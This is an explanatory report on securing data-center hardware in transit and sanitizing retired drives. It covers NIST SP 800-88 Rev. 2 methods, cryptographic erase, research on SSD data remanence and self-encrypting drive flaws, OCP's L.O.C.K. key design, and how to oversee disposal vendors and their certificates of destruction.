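Thieves already target data-center equipment on the road, which puts parts that leave the site at risk. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites expert estimates that thieves had taken more than $100 million worth since June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which relays an NBC investigation, gives the same figure, although its headline refers to "hundreds of millions". The article describes the theft of $38 million in equipment in one incident in Reno, Nevada, and of $10 million in rack components on their way to Texas.

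Thieves broke into the online accounts of freight brokers and carriers, looked up shipments and posed as shipping companies. In a few cases they rammed escort cars so the truck could get away, probably with the driver's help. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes similar thefts between Silicon Valley and Southern California.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the thieves wanted data. They took cables, memory, routers and copper wire as well as servers, and often arranged overseas buyers beforehand. Fortune links the black market to shortages of hardware, including memory chips. New equipment on its way to a data center holds no model weights or customer data, but used servers moving between sites may hold both, and a thief who takes one for resale gets its drives too.

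That appears to have happened to the French cloud company Scaleway. Thieves took one of its SSDs from a truck traveling between two of its data centers, and the drive ended up with a YouTuber who makes videos about data that survives formatting. Vumetric's *SSD belonging to Euro-cloud Scaleway was stolen from back of a truck* (2021), a summary of a news report, says the YouTuber returned it and told the company he had not copied its contents. Scaleway's chief executive disclosed the theft more than a year after it happened.

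Since thieves can read and alter bookings, the site shouldn't rely on the booking to identify a driver. Before releasing the load, staff can call the carrier on a number they already have and match the driver and license plate. Trackers sometimes help. Kundu's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* reported that police near Chicago found a stolen trailer of copper wire through its GPS tracker even though someone had changed the plates. In another theft, though, the thieves seem to have broadcast false coordinates so that the shipment appeared to be on course.

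Before a server travels, the operator should remove its drives, which may hold data, and destroy any that don't need to go. The operator should encrypt the rest and send them separately in numbered bags, with a named person responsible for them throughout the trip. The receiving site should get the decryption keys by another route, and only after its staff have checked every bag.

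## Choosing a sanitization method for drives and other media

After a part reaches locked storage, the operator has to decide how to sanitize it, which means making its data infeasible to recover with a given level of effort. U.S. federal agencies follow NIST SP 800-88, a guideline written for them. Many private companies also follow it, either voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

### Clear, purge and destroy

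Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, describe three methods.

| Method | What it does | Who it should stop | Can the media be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location a user can reach, or resets the device | Someone reading the drive through its normal connection | Yes |
| Purge | Uses the drive's built-in erase commands, or a physical process | A laboratory with the most advanced techniques | Usually |
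| Destroy | Ruins the media | The same laboratory | No |

Laboratory techniques for recovering data include fitting a new circuit board to a hard drive, electron microscopy and X-ray probing, according to SNIA (2022), a storage-industry association. A dead drive's fault may be in the electronics, with the data intact, so staff can't treat the drive as empty.

NIST recommends purge over clear whenever possible, including for drives that the operator plans to reuse internally, according to Connolly in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*. Connolly also cites a survey by his employer, Blancco, in which over 30 percent of enterprises had a data leak in the previous year, a third of them from redeployed drives or devices that still held data. That is about one enterprise in ten. Blancco sells erasure software, so it has an interest in the result.

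### What changed in Revision 2

NIST published Revision 2 in September 2025 to replace the 2014 version.

| Subject | Revision 1 (2014) | Revision 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Hands-on decisions about sanitizing media | An organization-wide program |
| Techniques | Instructions for each type of device | IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard the organization approves |
| Checking | Sampling a drive's contents after erasure | Checking for errors, then deciding whether to accept the result |
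| Degaussing (erasing with a strong magnetic field) | A purge or destroy technique for magnetic media | Not a destroy technique |
| Cloud storage | Not explicitly covered | Explicitly covered |

The old instructions went out of date quickly. For example, guidance from the University of Tennessee Health Science Center (UTHSC), which follows the 2014 approach, includes steps for resetting a Samsung Galaxy S5 running Android 4.4.2. IEEE 2883, a 2022 engineering standard, now covers the techniques for each type of storage, but NIST still gives its own guidance on cryptographic erase.

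A sanitization program sets out which method each kind of data needs, who makes the decision, who checks the result and what records to keep. Chandramouli and Hibbard note in the July 2025 draft that if tracking fails before sanitization, certificates show only that certain drives were sanitized, not that all of them were.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether the sanitization finished properly. Staff look at the erasure tool's status and any errors, or inspect what is left of a destroyed drive. Validation is the next step, and means deciding whether the result is good enough for the data the drive held.

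A sanitization operation can finish normally without adequately sanitizing the media. *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026), from the data-erasure company Jetico, gives the example of degaussing an SSD. The machine completes its cycle, but the data remains because flash doesn't store it magnetically. A shredder can also run normally and still leave pieces larger than the organization allows.

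NIST no longer expects staff to sample a drive's contents after clearing or purging, unless their organization requires it. Sampling reads the drive through the same connection that any other user has, so it can't reach hidden areas. The checks therefore rely heavily on the drive reporting its own status correctly, which is a reason to ask manufacturers for evidence.

### How cryptographic erase works

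Cryptographic erase destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. It usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever the drive's capacity. On a self-encrypting drive, the process works like this:

1. The drive generates a random media encryption key and encrypts everything it writes.
2. A second key usually encrypts the first one, a step called wrapping.
3. When staff order an erase, the drive overwrites one of these keys with zeros, ones or random data.
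4. The encrypted data remains, but nobody can read it without the key.
5. Staff check that the drive reported success, then record the command and the result.

This counts as a purge only under certain conditions.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption from first use | Older, unencrypted data survives on the drive | A setup record dated before the first data arrived |
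| Strong keys | An attacker can guess the key | The manufacturer's specifications and a certificate for the encryption module |
| Every copy of the key destroyed | Someone restores a backup of the key | Deletion logs, including those for backups |
| A successful erase | The key survives in a damaged part of the drive | The drive's status report and the manufacturer's description of how it handles errors |

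NIST requires at least 128 bits of security strength, according to BitRaser, another erasure company. The weakest part of the design sets the strength of the whole:

strength after erasure = the lowest of key strength, algorithm strength and wrapping strength

Suppose a drive encrypts its data with a 256-bit key but destroys only the wrapping key, which came from a password with 40 bits of strength. If the wrapped key is still on the drive, an attacker who can test a billion passwords a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

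The sample manufacturer's statement in the draft shows why an operator should read the details and not rely on a drive's success message alone. If the fictional drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that spot, continues, and can still report success. It also keeps its device logs, which it doesn't encrypt. Laboratory tests have also found real drives with faulty erase commands.

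The final version adds a caution about data that must stay secret for many years, because future computers, including quantum computers, could weaken today's encryption. This may matter more for customers' medical records than for a model's weights, which may lose their value long before that happens.

### Keys on the drive and keys elsewhere

Some operators store keys in an external key manager, a separate system that supplies them to servers.

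| | Key stored on the drive | Key in an external manager |
|---|---|---|
| How staff destroy it | Send the drive an erase command | Delete it from the manager and every backup |
| Does this work on a dead drive? | No | Yes, if no usable copy remains on the drive or elsewhere |
| Main weakness | Staff must trust the manufacturer's erase command | Forgotten backups or copies held by a third party |

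Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase when someone has backed up the keys, unless the organization is highly confident about where every copy went. They are also wary of encryption software, which often stores keys on the same drive as the data. In such cases they recommend adding another sanitization method. According to NIST, the final version of their guidance clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

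Each drive should have its own encryption key. If 100 drives share a key, staff can't destroy it to erase one drive without losing the data on the 99 still in use.

### Rules for classified storage

SP 800-88 does not apply to U.S. national security systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets its own, stricter rules for classified storage devices. It requires operators to deform a hard drive's platters, the disks that hold the data, after degaussing the drive. The agency warns that being on its approved list doesn't guarantee that a machine will keep working, so owners should retest it.

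That degausser list covers only magnetic hard drives and tape. For destroying solid-state drives under IEEE 2883, Jetico gives a particle size of about 2 mm and lists incineration and melting as alternatives. An operator handling classified drives should take the particle-size limit from the NSA's Policy Manual 9-12, which covers storage-device destruction.

According to SNIA, IEEE 2883 doesn't approve shredding or pulverizing, because a 2 mm square of a hard-drive platter can hold a large amount of recoverable data. At a recording density of one terabit per square inch, a plausible figure for a modern drive, a piece that size holds about 775 MB on each side, enough for 24 million 32-byte encryption keys.

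The sources disagree about disintegration, which breaks a drive into very small particles. SNIA lists only melting and incineration as approved, while Jetico also lists disintegration. An operator should check the current IEEE standard before buying a machine. Either way, an ordinary on-site shredder isn't enough for a drive that held unreleased weights, since Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding except for the least sensitive data. Staff can still shred drives to make theft less attractive, as long as they guard the fragments until someone melts or incinerates them.

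### ISO/IEC 27040 and the standards to come

ISO/IEC 27040 is an international standard for storage security. Its 2015 edition contained only recommendations and shared much of its text with NIST's 2014 guideline because many of the same people wrote both, according to SNIA (2022). The second edition, from 2024, sets requirements for sanitization and refers readers to IEEE 2883 for techniques (SNIA, 2024). NIST now draws on IEEE 2883 too, so an operator can follow both NIST and ISO with one set of technical procedures.

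The industry association also reports that IEEE published a guide to choosing sanitization methods in 2025 and is preparing two standards, one on purging and destruction and one on cloud storage. A contract should therefore ask for the current edition of IEEE 2883 and give the date of any older edition it allows.

### Why people still ask for multiple overwrites

Many buyers still expect a tool to overwrite a drive several times. This expectation comes from DoD 5220.22-M, a U.S. Department of Defense manual, and similar rules. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that such procedures used as many as 39 passes, and advise against them because the extra passes add very little protection. If one pass isn't enough, they recommend purging or destroying the drive.

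Software and paperwork keep the old rules in use. KillDisk's *Sanitization Types* advertises more than 20 overwriting methods. In *What NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 Changes for Device Sanitization*, Phonecheck, a company that sells erasure tools, says most contracts with disposal vendors still cite the 2014 guideline. A required number of passes is also easy to write into a contract and to check.

Overwriting can miss data on flash drives because they contain spare capacity that the user can't address. The controller moves data around to avoid wearing out individual cells, so old copies can end up in the spare capacity. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of flash but offers 900 GB to the user. Overwriting all 900 GB could leave up to 124 GB untouched, or 12 percent of the flash, and further passes aren't guaranteed to reach it.

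Repeated overwriting is also slow. A 30 TB drive that writes 5 GB a second needs 100 minutes for one pass and 65 hours for 39 passes. Each pass adds wear to the flash.

### A decision procedure

An operator can combine the NIST guidance and the technical standards into a few steps:

1. Identify the most sensitive data the item ever held. Unreleased weights and the keys that unlock them belong in the highest category.
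2. Check whether the item responds to commands. If it doesn't, plan to destroy it unless staff can prove that it held only encrypted data and that no copy of the key remains.
3. Decide whether it will leave the operator's control. NIST counts a repair as under control if a contract protects the data, but not a warranty exchange in which the part never comes back.
4. For a working drive that stays, purge it. For one that leaves, purge it if the data was of low or moderate sensitivity and destroy it if the data was highly sensitive.
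5. Choose the technique for the media type, then verify, validate and record the result.

| Media | Purge | Destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | Built-in sanitize command, or cryptographic erase | Melt or incinerate |
| Solid-state drive | Built-in block erase, or cryptographic erase | Melt, incinerate or, on Jetico's reading, disintegrate to about 2 mm |
| Magnetic tape | Overwrite, or degauss with a machine matched to the tape | Incinerate |
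| Rented cloud storage | Cryptographic erase | Not available to the customer |

A cloud customer usually can't reach the physical drive, so Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that cryptographic erase may be its only option. This method only works if the data was encrypted before it was stored, so a developer needs to arrange encryption before it uploads its first checkpoint.

### A healthy 30 TB drive

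Suppose a working 30 TB solid-state drive held checkpoints that the storage software encrypted with a 256-bit key. Records show that encryption was on from the start, and an external key manager stores the key and keeps backups for 90 days.

Deleting the key today leaves a copy in the backups for up to three months. Staff should therefore also run the drive's block erase, which targets the stored data rather than the key. They check the erase status, accept the result, and record both the key deletion and the block erase. The drive can then return to service in the same operator's storage system.

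Selling the drive is harder to justify if the checkpoints came from an unreleased model. NIST advises destroying highly sensitive media that leaves the organization, according to Connolly, whose employer sells erasure software and so has a commercial interest in the opposite advice. Destroying 1,000 such drives, at an assumed $4,000 each, would cost $4 million in resale or reuse value. Internal reuse avoids much of that loss. If the developer later publishes the model, the operator can lower the drive's sensitivity rating, provided the drive held nothing else sensitive.

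### A dead, unencrypted boot drive

If a boot drive has stopped responding and was never encrypted, staff have to physically destroy it, because they can't overwrite it or send it an erase command, and it has no encryption key to destroy.

A failed boot drive that staff can't erase, like any other such drive, should stay in locked storage and not go back under warranty. Staff should also change any passwords stored on it, starting with those that give access to other machines. If the server had two mirrored boot drives, the surviving one holds the same data and will need the same care when staff retire it.

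### An accelerator board going to resale

Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft lists working memory, flash memory and networking devices among the things that can hold data, but it doesn't name accelerators or BMCs. The general method still applies to both, but NIST gives no specific procedure for either. Jetico's summary of the IEEE techniques covers drives, tape and optical discs, but not accelerator boards.

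The operator therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's statement of volatility. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend asking for one, but warn that manufacturers describe volatility in different ways.

The board's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held the weights, and there is no published figure for how long its data lasts without power. Staff should therefore leave the board unpowered in locked storage for a day, which takes little effort and is far longer than data lasts in ordinary memory at room temperature.

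For the board's flash, staff can rewrite the firmware from the manufacturer's copy and reset the settings. If the device offers no way to overwrite its storage, NIST accepts a factory reset as a clear, which is weaker than a purge, provided users can't retrieve the old data through the normal interface. The manufacturer should confirm in writing that customers' data never reaches the flash. Otherwise, an operator with highly sensitive data has to assume the flash could leak data, and keep or destroy a board that may have cost $30,000.

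Other parts on the same tray need separate decisions. A verified reset may be enough for an ordinary network card, but staff should purge a DPU's storage or keep the DPU. They should also purge a BMC's flash. If the manufacturer offers no way to do that, they should remove the module before the sale and destroy it.

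## Why solid-state drives are hard to erase

Whether an operator can safely reuse a solid-state drive depends largely on whether its erase command works. This is hard to check from the outside because the computer doesn't control where the drive stores data.

### Pages, blocks and the translation layer

Flash memory stores data as electric charge trapped in cells. A drive writes data in pages of a few kilobytes but can erase only whole blocks. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) examined chips with 64 to 256 pages per block. Writing can change a 1 to a 0, but only erasing can change it back, so the drive can't overwrite a page without erasing its whole block.

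Instead, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere. Its flash translation layer, a map maintained by the drive's firmware, then points the computer's address to the new page. The old page drops off the map, but its contents stay in the flash until the controller needs the space. It then copies any current data out of the block that holds the old page and erases the block, a process called garbage collection.

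Blocks also wear out. Manufacturers rated the chips in the study for between 5,000 and 100,000 cycles of writing and erasing. To make a drive last, the controller spreads these cycles evenly across the flash. This wear leveling creates more leftover copies. When the team wrote 1,000 small files to one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some files.

All of this requires spare flash that the computer can't address. The drives in the study had 6 to 25 percent more flash than their advertised capacity. At those rates, a 3.84 TB cache drive in a DGX B300 would have 230 to 960 GB of spare flash. The upper figure is enough to hold nearly all of a one-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

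### A 16-page drive

A hypothetical tiny drive has four blocks of four pages each. The computer can use only 12 addresses, although the drive has 16 pages, and all 12 hold secret data. Someone tries to erase the drive by writing zeros to every address in order.

| Step | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the overwrite | Secrets 1–4 | Secrets 5–8 | Secrets 9–12 | Empty |
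| Zeros to addresses 1–4 | Old secrets 1–4 | Secrets 5–8 | Secrets 9–12 | Zeros |
| Zeros to addresses 5–8 | Zeros | Old secrets 5–8 | Secrets 9–12 | Zeros |
| Zeros to addresses 9–12 | Zeros | Zeros | **Old secrets 9–12** | Zeros |

Block C still holds a third of the secrets, but a check through the drive's normal connection would miss them because every address now returns zeros. A second pass would start by erasing block C, so two passes would be enough here.

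A solid-state drive's controller may erase old blocks in the background, which helps clear leftover data. But it may also stop using a block that has become unreliable, and overwriting the drive, even repeatedly, will not reach the data in that block.

### What the 2011 tests found

Wei and colleagues tested 12 drives, including three USB devices. They filled each drive with a recognizable pattern and tried to erase it. Then they dismantled the drive and read the flash chips directly, so they could find any remaining data that was not accessible through the controller.

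| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Eight drives claimed to support it. It worked on four and failed on three, and the eighth encrypted its data, so the team couldn't check it |
| Overwriting the whole drive | One pass was enough on one drive and two on six others. An eighth still held about 1 GB, or 1 percent, after 20 passes |
| Overwriting a single file | All 13 published methods failed. In each method's worst run, 4 to 76 percent of the file survived on the solid-state drives |
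| Overwriting free space 100 times | 79 to 87 percent of the deleted files survived on the solid-state drive tested |
| Degaussing | All data survived on all seven chips tested |

One of the three failures of the built-in erase command was more dangerous than the other two. That drive reported success but erased nothing, and a computer could still open its file system. Staff who relied on the status report would have missed this. The other two drives would erase only if their firmware had recently restarted, but they correctly reported that the command had failed.

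The evidence is weaker for three of the four successes. Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues describe those three drives as encrypting their data, and for that reason they draw no conclusions about overwriting on them.

The whole-drive overwriting results apply to drives filled in order. Random writing is a harder test, but the team skipped it on four of the drives because a single random pass took 58 hours or more. On another drive, a four-pass commercial tool removed everything when the original data had been written in order, but left one fragment of the pattern when the data had been written in random order.

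The single-file results matter most for an AI company because training software regularly saves new checkpoints and deletes old ones while the drive stays in use. Ordinary deletion is even less effective than overwriting. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) reports recovering all of the data after standard delete and erase commands in Windows and Linux. An operator should therefore assume that a drive may still hold any checkpoint stored on it since its last full purge, even if the file system lists only one.

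### Whether the failures persist

No published study appears to have repeated the 2011 test on a broad range of current SATA and NVMe drives (the two common connection types for solid-state drives). A contributor to a cryptography mailing list asked for such a study in *Data remanence on solid state storage*. So nobody outside the industry can say how many drives on sale today would report a successful erase but leave the data intact.

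Erase commands have improved since 2011, when the standard for the "sanitize" command, which erases every block that holds user data, was still a draft and none of the 12 drives supported it. All three main drive standards now include a sanitize command. In *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, one owner reports that a Samsung 990 PRO, a consumer drive, supports both block erase and cryptographic erase.

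Staff need to choose the right command, because some weaker ones have similar names. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner et al., 2025) describes the commands for eMMC, a type of flash chip with its own controller. After an ordinary erase, the chip returns only zeros or only ones, but the controller may postpone physically erasing the data. The sanitize command forces the chip to remove the data from all areas that users can no longer reach. If a server's BMC uses eMMC, staff should ask its manufacturer about the sanitize command.

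Checking whether an erase worked has become easier, at least in principle. After a block erase, an ordinary read usually fails because the drive's error correction can't decode the erased flash. SNIA reported in 2024 that the NVMe standard had added a verification state, in which a drive that has just finished sanitizing returns the contents of its flash despite those errors. Buyers can require this feature, but it relies on the controller to return the flash's actual contents, so it doesn't replace opening a sample of drives.

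Buddhanoy (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, showed that data can persist after a correctly executed block erase. Modern flash stacks its cells in many layers, and data that has sat in a cell for a long time can leave a faint trace. Buddhanoy used individual chips that had been artificially aged, and the erase tests covered chips storing one or two bits per cell, while high-capacity drives usually store three or four. An ordinary thief is unlikely to attempt this kind of recovery, but the possibility is a reason to encrypt unreleased weights as well as erase them.

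### The case for built-in commands

Manufacturers argue that a modern purge command is the best way to erase a drive, as long as the drive implements it properly, because they know where the spare flash is and the user doesn't. SNIA's *Is the Data Really Gone?* explains that a sanitize overwrite reaches every physical location.

Wei and colleagues largely agreed. They concluded that built-in commands are effective when manufacturers implement them correctly, and the failures they found were bugs, which manufacturers can fix. They objected that a customer couldn't tell a good implementation from a bad one, so they wanted commands whose results anyone could verify.

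The largest customers seem to share that concern. According to the OCP (2025) specification for a new key-management design, written by engineers from Google, Microsoft and several drive makers, cloud providers destroy drives by default before they leave a data center and generally don't consider the drives' own erase features trustworthy enough. The specification cites a study of self-encrypting drives as evidence.

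### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel analyzed the firmware of nine drive models to find out whether someone who had a switched-off, locked drive could read it without the password. The models came from three manufacturers that together sold roughly 60 percent of solid-state drives between 2014 and 2018.

| Model | Could someone get past the encryption? |
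|---|---|
| Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300 | Yes |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | Yes |
| SanDisk X600 | Probably |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Depends on the settings |
| Samsung 950 PRO | Probably not |

The most serious flaw was that the password had no mathematical connection to the encryption key. The drive stored everything it needed to decrypt the data and only checked the password before doing so. Some drives also had a second, factory-set password that still worked unless the owner changed or disabled it.

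Another flaw came from wear leveling. A drive may first store its key unprotected and encrypt it only when the owner sets a password. If the controller writes the protected version to a new page, the unprotected one can remain in the old page. The Samsung 840 EVO had this problem. Samsung told the researchers that later models, starting with the 850 EVO, keep the key at a fixed physical location.

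Meijer and van Gastel blame the standards as well as the manufacturers. Opal, the main standard for self-encrypting drives, required many complicated features but had no reference design, so each company came up with its own implementation. The compliance tests checked only whether a drive responded correctly to commands.

The drives in the study were consumer models, so the findings don't show whether data-center drives have the same flaws. CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) warned that similar flaws might exist in other products, which nobody had reported testing.

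### How vendors and Microsoft responded

The researchers gave the manufacturers up to six months to prepare before publishing. Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung updated its portable drives but told owners of its internal ones to install encryption software. Western Digital, which owns SanDisk, later issued an update for the X600.

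Seagate, whose drives were not in the study, told CERT that its self-encrypting drives already prevented these attacks. The company cited certificates from independent laboratories under two security standards, FIPS 140 and Common Criteria. Those laboratories examine how a drive handles its keys, so the certificates are better evidence than the compliance tests that Meijer and van Gastel criticized.

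The flaws also affected people who thought they were using software encryption. Microsoft's BitLocker switched off its own encryption whenever a drive reported that it had built-in encryption. Microsoft published instructions for changing this and then made software encryption the default in a preview version of Windows 10. Changing the setting didn't protect existing data until BitLocker encrypted the drive again. Operators should check whether the drive or the software is encrypting their data, whatever operating system they use.

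### Consequences for cryptographic erase

Most of these flaws affect locking, not erasing. A drive may fail to tie its encryption key to the password but still destroy and replace the key on command. Someone who steals the drive while it is locked may be able to read it, but nobody can read the old data after the erase. An operator that relies on locking to protect failed drives in transit may therefore be exposed even if the erase command works.

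On a drive that encrypts its data, wear leveling can leave an old copy of the key in a page the drive no longer tracks. The data may then be recoverable even after the current copy of the key is destroyed. Wei and colleagues concluded that opening an encrypting drive can't confirm that the key is gone. The encrypted data looks the same whether or not a key survives.

This is another reason to follow a cryptographic erase with a block erase. Wei and colleagues describe one such procedure, SAFE, in which a drive destroys its keys, erases every block and then stays in a state that lets a laboratory confirm the block erase.

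### Drives that no longer respond

A drive with a dead controller can't carry out any of these commands, though its chips may still hold all their data. Flash keeps data without power, unlike ordinary memory, so waiting doesn't help. Manufacturers guarantee that new flash will keep its data for at least 10 years, according to Wei and colleagues, though worn chips lose it sooner.

Attackers with modest resources can also read a dead drive if its data isn't encrypted. The team built its chip-reading equipment for $1,000 and estimated that a simpler version would cost $200 and take only moderate skill to make.

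If the drive encrypted its own data, the key is probably on the drive too, so the protection depends on how well the manufacturer tied the key to a password. The read-only drives that Salpekar and colleagues described present a similar problem, because they may reject commands to erase their data.

### What a shredder has to achieve

A solid-state drive is mostly empty space around a thin circuit board with a few chips on it. Crushing the case or snapping the board can leave every chip intact. A typical flash chip measures about 12 by 18 mm, so a shredder that cuts hard drives into 40 mm strips could let whole chips through.

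Each chip can hold a lot. Manufacturers stack several pieces of silicon, called dies, inside one package. Suppose a package has 16 dies, each storing 128 GB on 50 square millimeters:

capacity of the package = 16 × 128 GB = about 2 TB

data in a 2 mm square fragment of one die = 128 GB × 4 ÷ 50 = about 10 GB

One undamaged package could hold two copies of a one-trillion-parameter model, although a drive normally spreads a large file over many packages. If the package's whole stack of dies broke along the same lines and stayed together, a 2 mm fragment would contain pieces of all 16 dies, which together could hold about 160 GB.

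A fragment is much harder to read than a whole chip, because breaking a die cuts the wiring used to read its cells. Still, the numbers are the reason the strictest rules call for melting or incineration. At a minimum, the machine has to break every die, and staff should inspect the output for intact chips.

Chips that survive can also end up in other products. Schneider and colleagues found old user data on 75 of 614 cheap USB drives sold as new, which they attribute to recycled memory chips.

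### Encrypting before the data reaches the drive

The simplest way to avoid depending on the drive is for the server to encrypt data before writing it and keep the key somewhere else. Old copies, spare flash and worn-out blocks then hold only ciphertext.

Self-encrypting drives became popular partly because software encryption used to be slow. Meijer and van Gastel argue that the drives no longer have this advantage, since ordinary processors now have built-in instructions for encryption. Software is also easier for outsiders to inspect than a drive's firmware. With software encryption, however, the server holds the key in its memory while it runs, which is why the draining and waiting procedure matters.

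A newer option, Key Per I/O, lets the drive encrypt data with keys that the server supplies. The Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per I/O Security Subsystem Class (SSC) Specification FAQ* (2024) describes it as fine-grained, meaning that different data on the same drive can have different keys. In a design from SNIA (2022), an outside key service creates and stores the keys, and the server loads them into temporary storage on the drive.

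Encrypting each checkpoint with its own key could let staff make one checkpoint unreadable by deleting that key, without finding the leftover copies or affecting other data on the drive. The drive's firmware still handles the keys, though, so a bug could leave a copy of a key in an unexpected place.

### An open design for drive keys

L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) is designed to remove the drive's firmware from this problem. It comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), in which data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. Google and Microsoft engineers gave three reasons for L.O.C.K. in slides published by Future of Memory and Storage (2024): encryption quality varies between drives, auditing it is tedious, and fixing drives already in use is extremely hard.

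The design adds a separate key manager to the drive's controller chip. It builds on Caliptra, an open design for a "root of trust", the small part of a chip that protects its most important secrets. Only the key manager can load encryption keys into the hardware that encrypts the data. The drive's ordinary firmware can direct the key manager to use a key but has no access to the key itself.

Each encryption key depends on several others, and losing any one of them makes the data unreadable.

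| Key | Where it is | What destroying it erases |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner's key | With the owner, or on the drive behind a password | The data tied to that key |
| Optional access key | With an outside party, never stored permanently on the drive | The data that needs that party's approval |
| Drive key, part one | In the drive's flash | Everything on the drive |
| Drive key, part two | Derived from a secret in the chip's fuses | Everything on the drive |

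Storing the secret in fuses avoids the problem that wear leveling causes. Fuses are physical elements on the chip that the controller can't copy to another page, so when the drive destroys the secret, no old version should survive in the flash. The drive can then report that it is in an erased state, in a form that a remote system can check.

OCP designed this to withstand attackers as capable as a national government, who might steal a drive, run their own firmware on it and take the chip apart. The optional access key should also help with dead drives, because the drive has no permanent copy and staff can delete the key at the outside service.

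With L.O.C.K., drive firmware still controls which key covers which part of the drive and who may replace a key, so a manufacturer could make mistakes there. OCP therefore expects each product to go through S.A.F.E., its program for independent firmware reviews. SNIA (2025) describes that program as a way to avoid repeating the same audit for every customer.

OCP released version 1.0 of the specification in September 2025 and has since drafted corrections. The CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the open-source code, reports that Caliptra 2.1 includes a working implementation. Google and Microsoft have committed to using the design in their storage products.

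Buyers may still have to wait for drives that support L.O.C.K. Kioxia helped to develop it, but StorageNewsletter's *Kioxia Introduces First PCIe 6.0 Enterprise SSDs* (2026) doesn't list it among the security options for the company's newest enterprise drives. In August 2026, those drives were available only as samples to selected customers. An operator signing a long supply contract could ask each manufacturer when it will support L.O.C.K. and whether it will publish the independent review.

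### Testing a sample of drives

Until then, an operator that wants to reuse drives can pay an independent laboratory to erase a few and examine their chips. Wei and colleagues recommended testing each implementation before trusting it, because results varied between manufacturers and firmware versions. Each test therefore covers only one model running one firmware version, and the operator needs a new test after a firmware update.

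The number of drives depends on the kind of fault. A bug that affects every drive of a model will show up in the first one. An occasional fault needs a larger sample. If every drive in the sample passes, the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out, with 95 percent confidence, is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of drives tested)

If a laboratory finds no leftover data on a sample of five erased drives, the erasure could still be failing on up to 45 percent of all the drives, at 95 percent confidence. With a sample of 60, that limit falls to about 5 percent. The test destroys the drives, so at an assumed $4,000 each, a sample of 60 costs $240,000 before the laboratory's fee. That could make sense for an operator retiring tens of thousands of identical drives, but not for one with a few hundred.

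## Disposal vendors and certificates of destruction

An operator sends any drives it doesn't erase or destroy itself to an ITAD vendor, and from then on it depends on the vendor's staff and the vendor's own records.

### A pallet of 500 drives

i-SIGMA's *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026) sets out how vendors should handle drives retired from a data center. Vendors must follow it to earn the NAID AAA certificate from i-SIGMA, the trade association for companies that destroy data.

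The driver must give the customer a receipt listing the type and quantity of the material. A receipt for "500 drives" meets this rule, so if a driver swapped a good drive for a broken one, the count would still match. The driver must keep the cab and cargo box locked, and the vendor must be able to track the route, for example by GPS.

On the way to the plant, the vendor can leave the pallet at a collection site for up to three business days, with an alarm but without the cameras that i-SIGMA requires at a plant. If the pallet stays longer, or staff sort or repack it there, the site counts as a transfer station, which needs cameras and can hold the pallet for up to 15 business days.

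At the plant, staff unpack the drives, scan their serial numbers and sort them. They should normally shred drives within three business days of arrival, or 15 for an unusually large job, while erasing can take up to 30 days. The vendor sells the erased drives, sends the shredded ones to a recycler and issues its paperwork.

| Stage | Who has the drives | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup | Driver | Everything, if its staff count and seal the load |
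| Road and collection site | Driver, then site staff | The truck's position, if the vendor shares it |
| **Unpacking and scanning** | Vendor's dock staff | Nothing until the vendor sends its list |
| **Erasing or shredding** | Vendor's technicians | Nothing, without a witness or video |
| **Resale or scrap** | Broker, buyer or recycler | Whatever sales records the contract requires |

The operator can no longer see the drives once the truck doors close. For the stages in bold, it usually has only the vendor's account of what happened.

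### What a certificate of destruction proves

A certificate of destruction is a statement, signed by an employee of the vendor, that the vendor destroyed or erased a customer's items. It normally gives the date, the method and either a quantity or a list of serial numbers, but no outsider confirms it. Many certificates also claim compliance with NIST SP 800-88. i-SIGMA, an association that sells a competing form of assurance, correctly points out that the NIST guideline has no outside audit, so nobody routinely checks such claims.

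| | Batch certificate | Certificate with serial numbers | Witnessed shredding on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | "500 drives, shredded", and a date | Each drive's number, method and result | The same, with the operator's own signature |
| What the operator can check | The total | Every drive against its own inventory | Each drive as it enters the machine |
| What it could miss | Any swap that leaves the count unchanged | A number that someone entered without destroying the drive | A label that someone moved before the witness arrived |

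NAID AAA-certified vendors must record hard-drive serial numbers and return the list to the customer, unless the customer signs an agreement to opt out. For solid-state drives, vendors must record serial numbers only "where possible". Operators should refuse to sign the opt-out and require a list of serial numbers for both types of drive.

At 30 seconds per drive, two people could watch a shredding truck process the whole pallet in just over four hours. At $100 an hour each, witnessing would cost less than $2 per drive.

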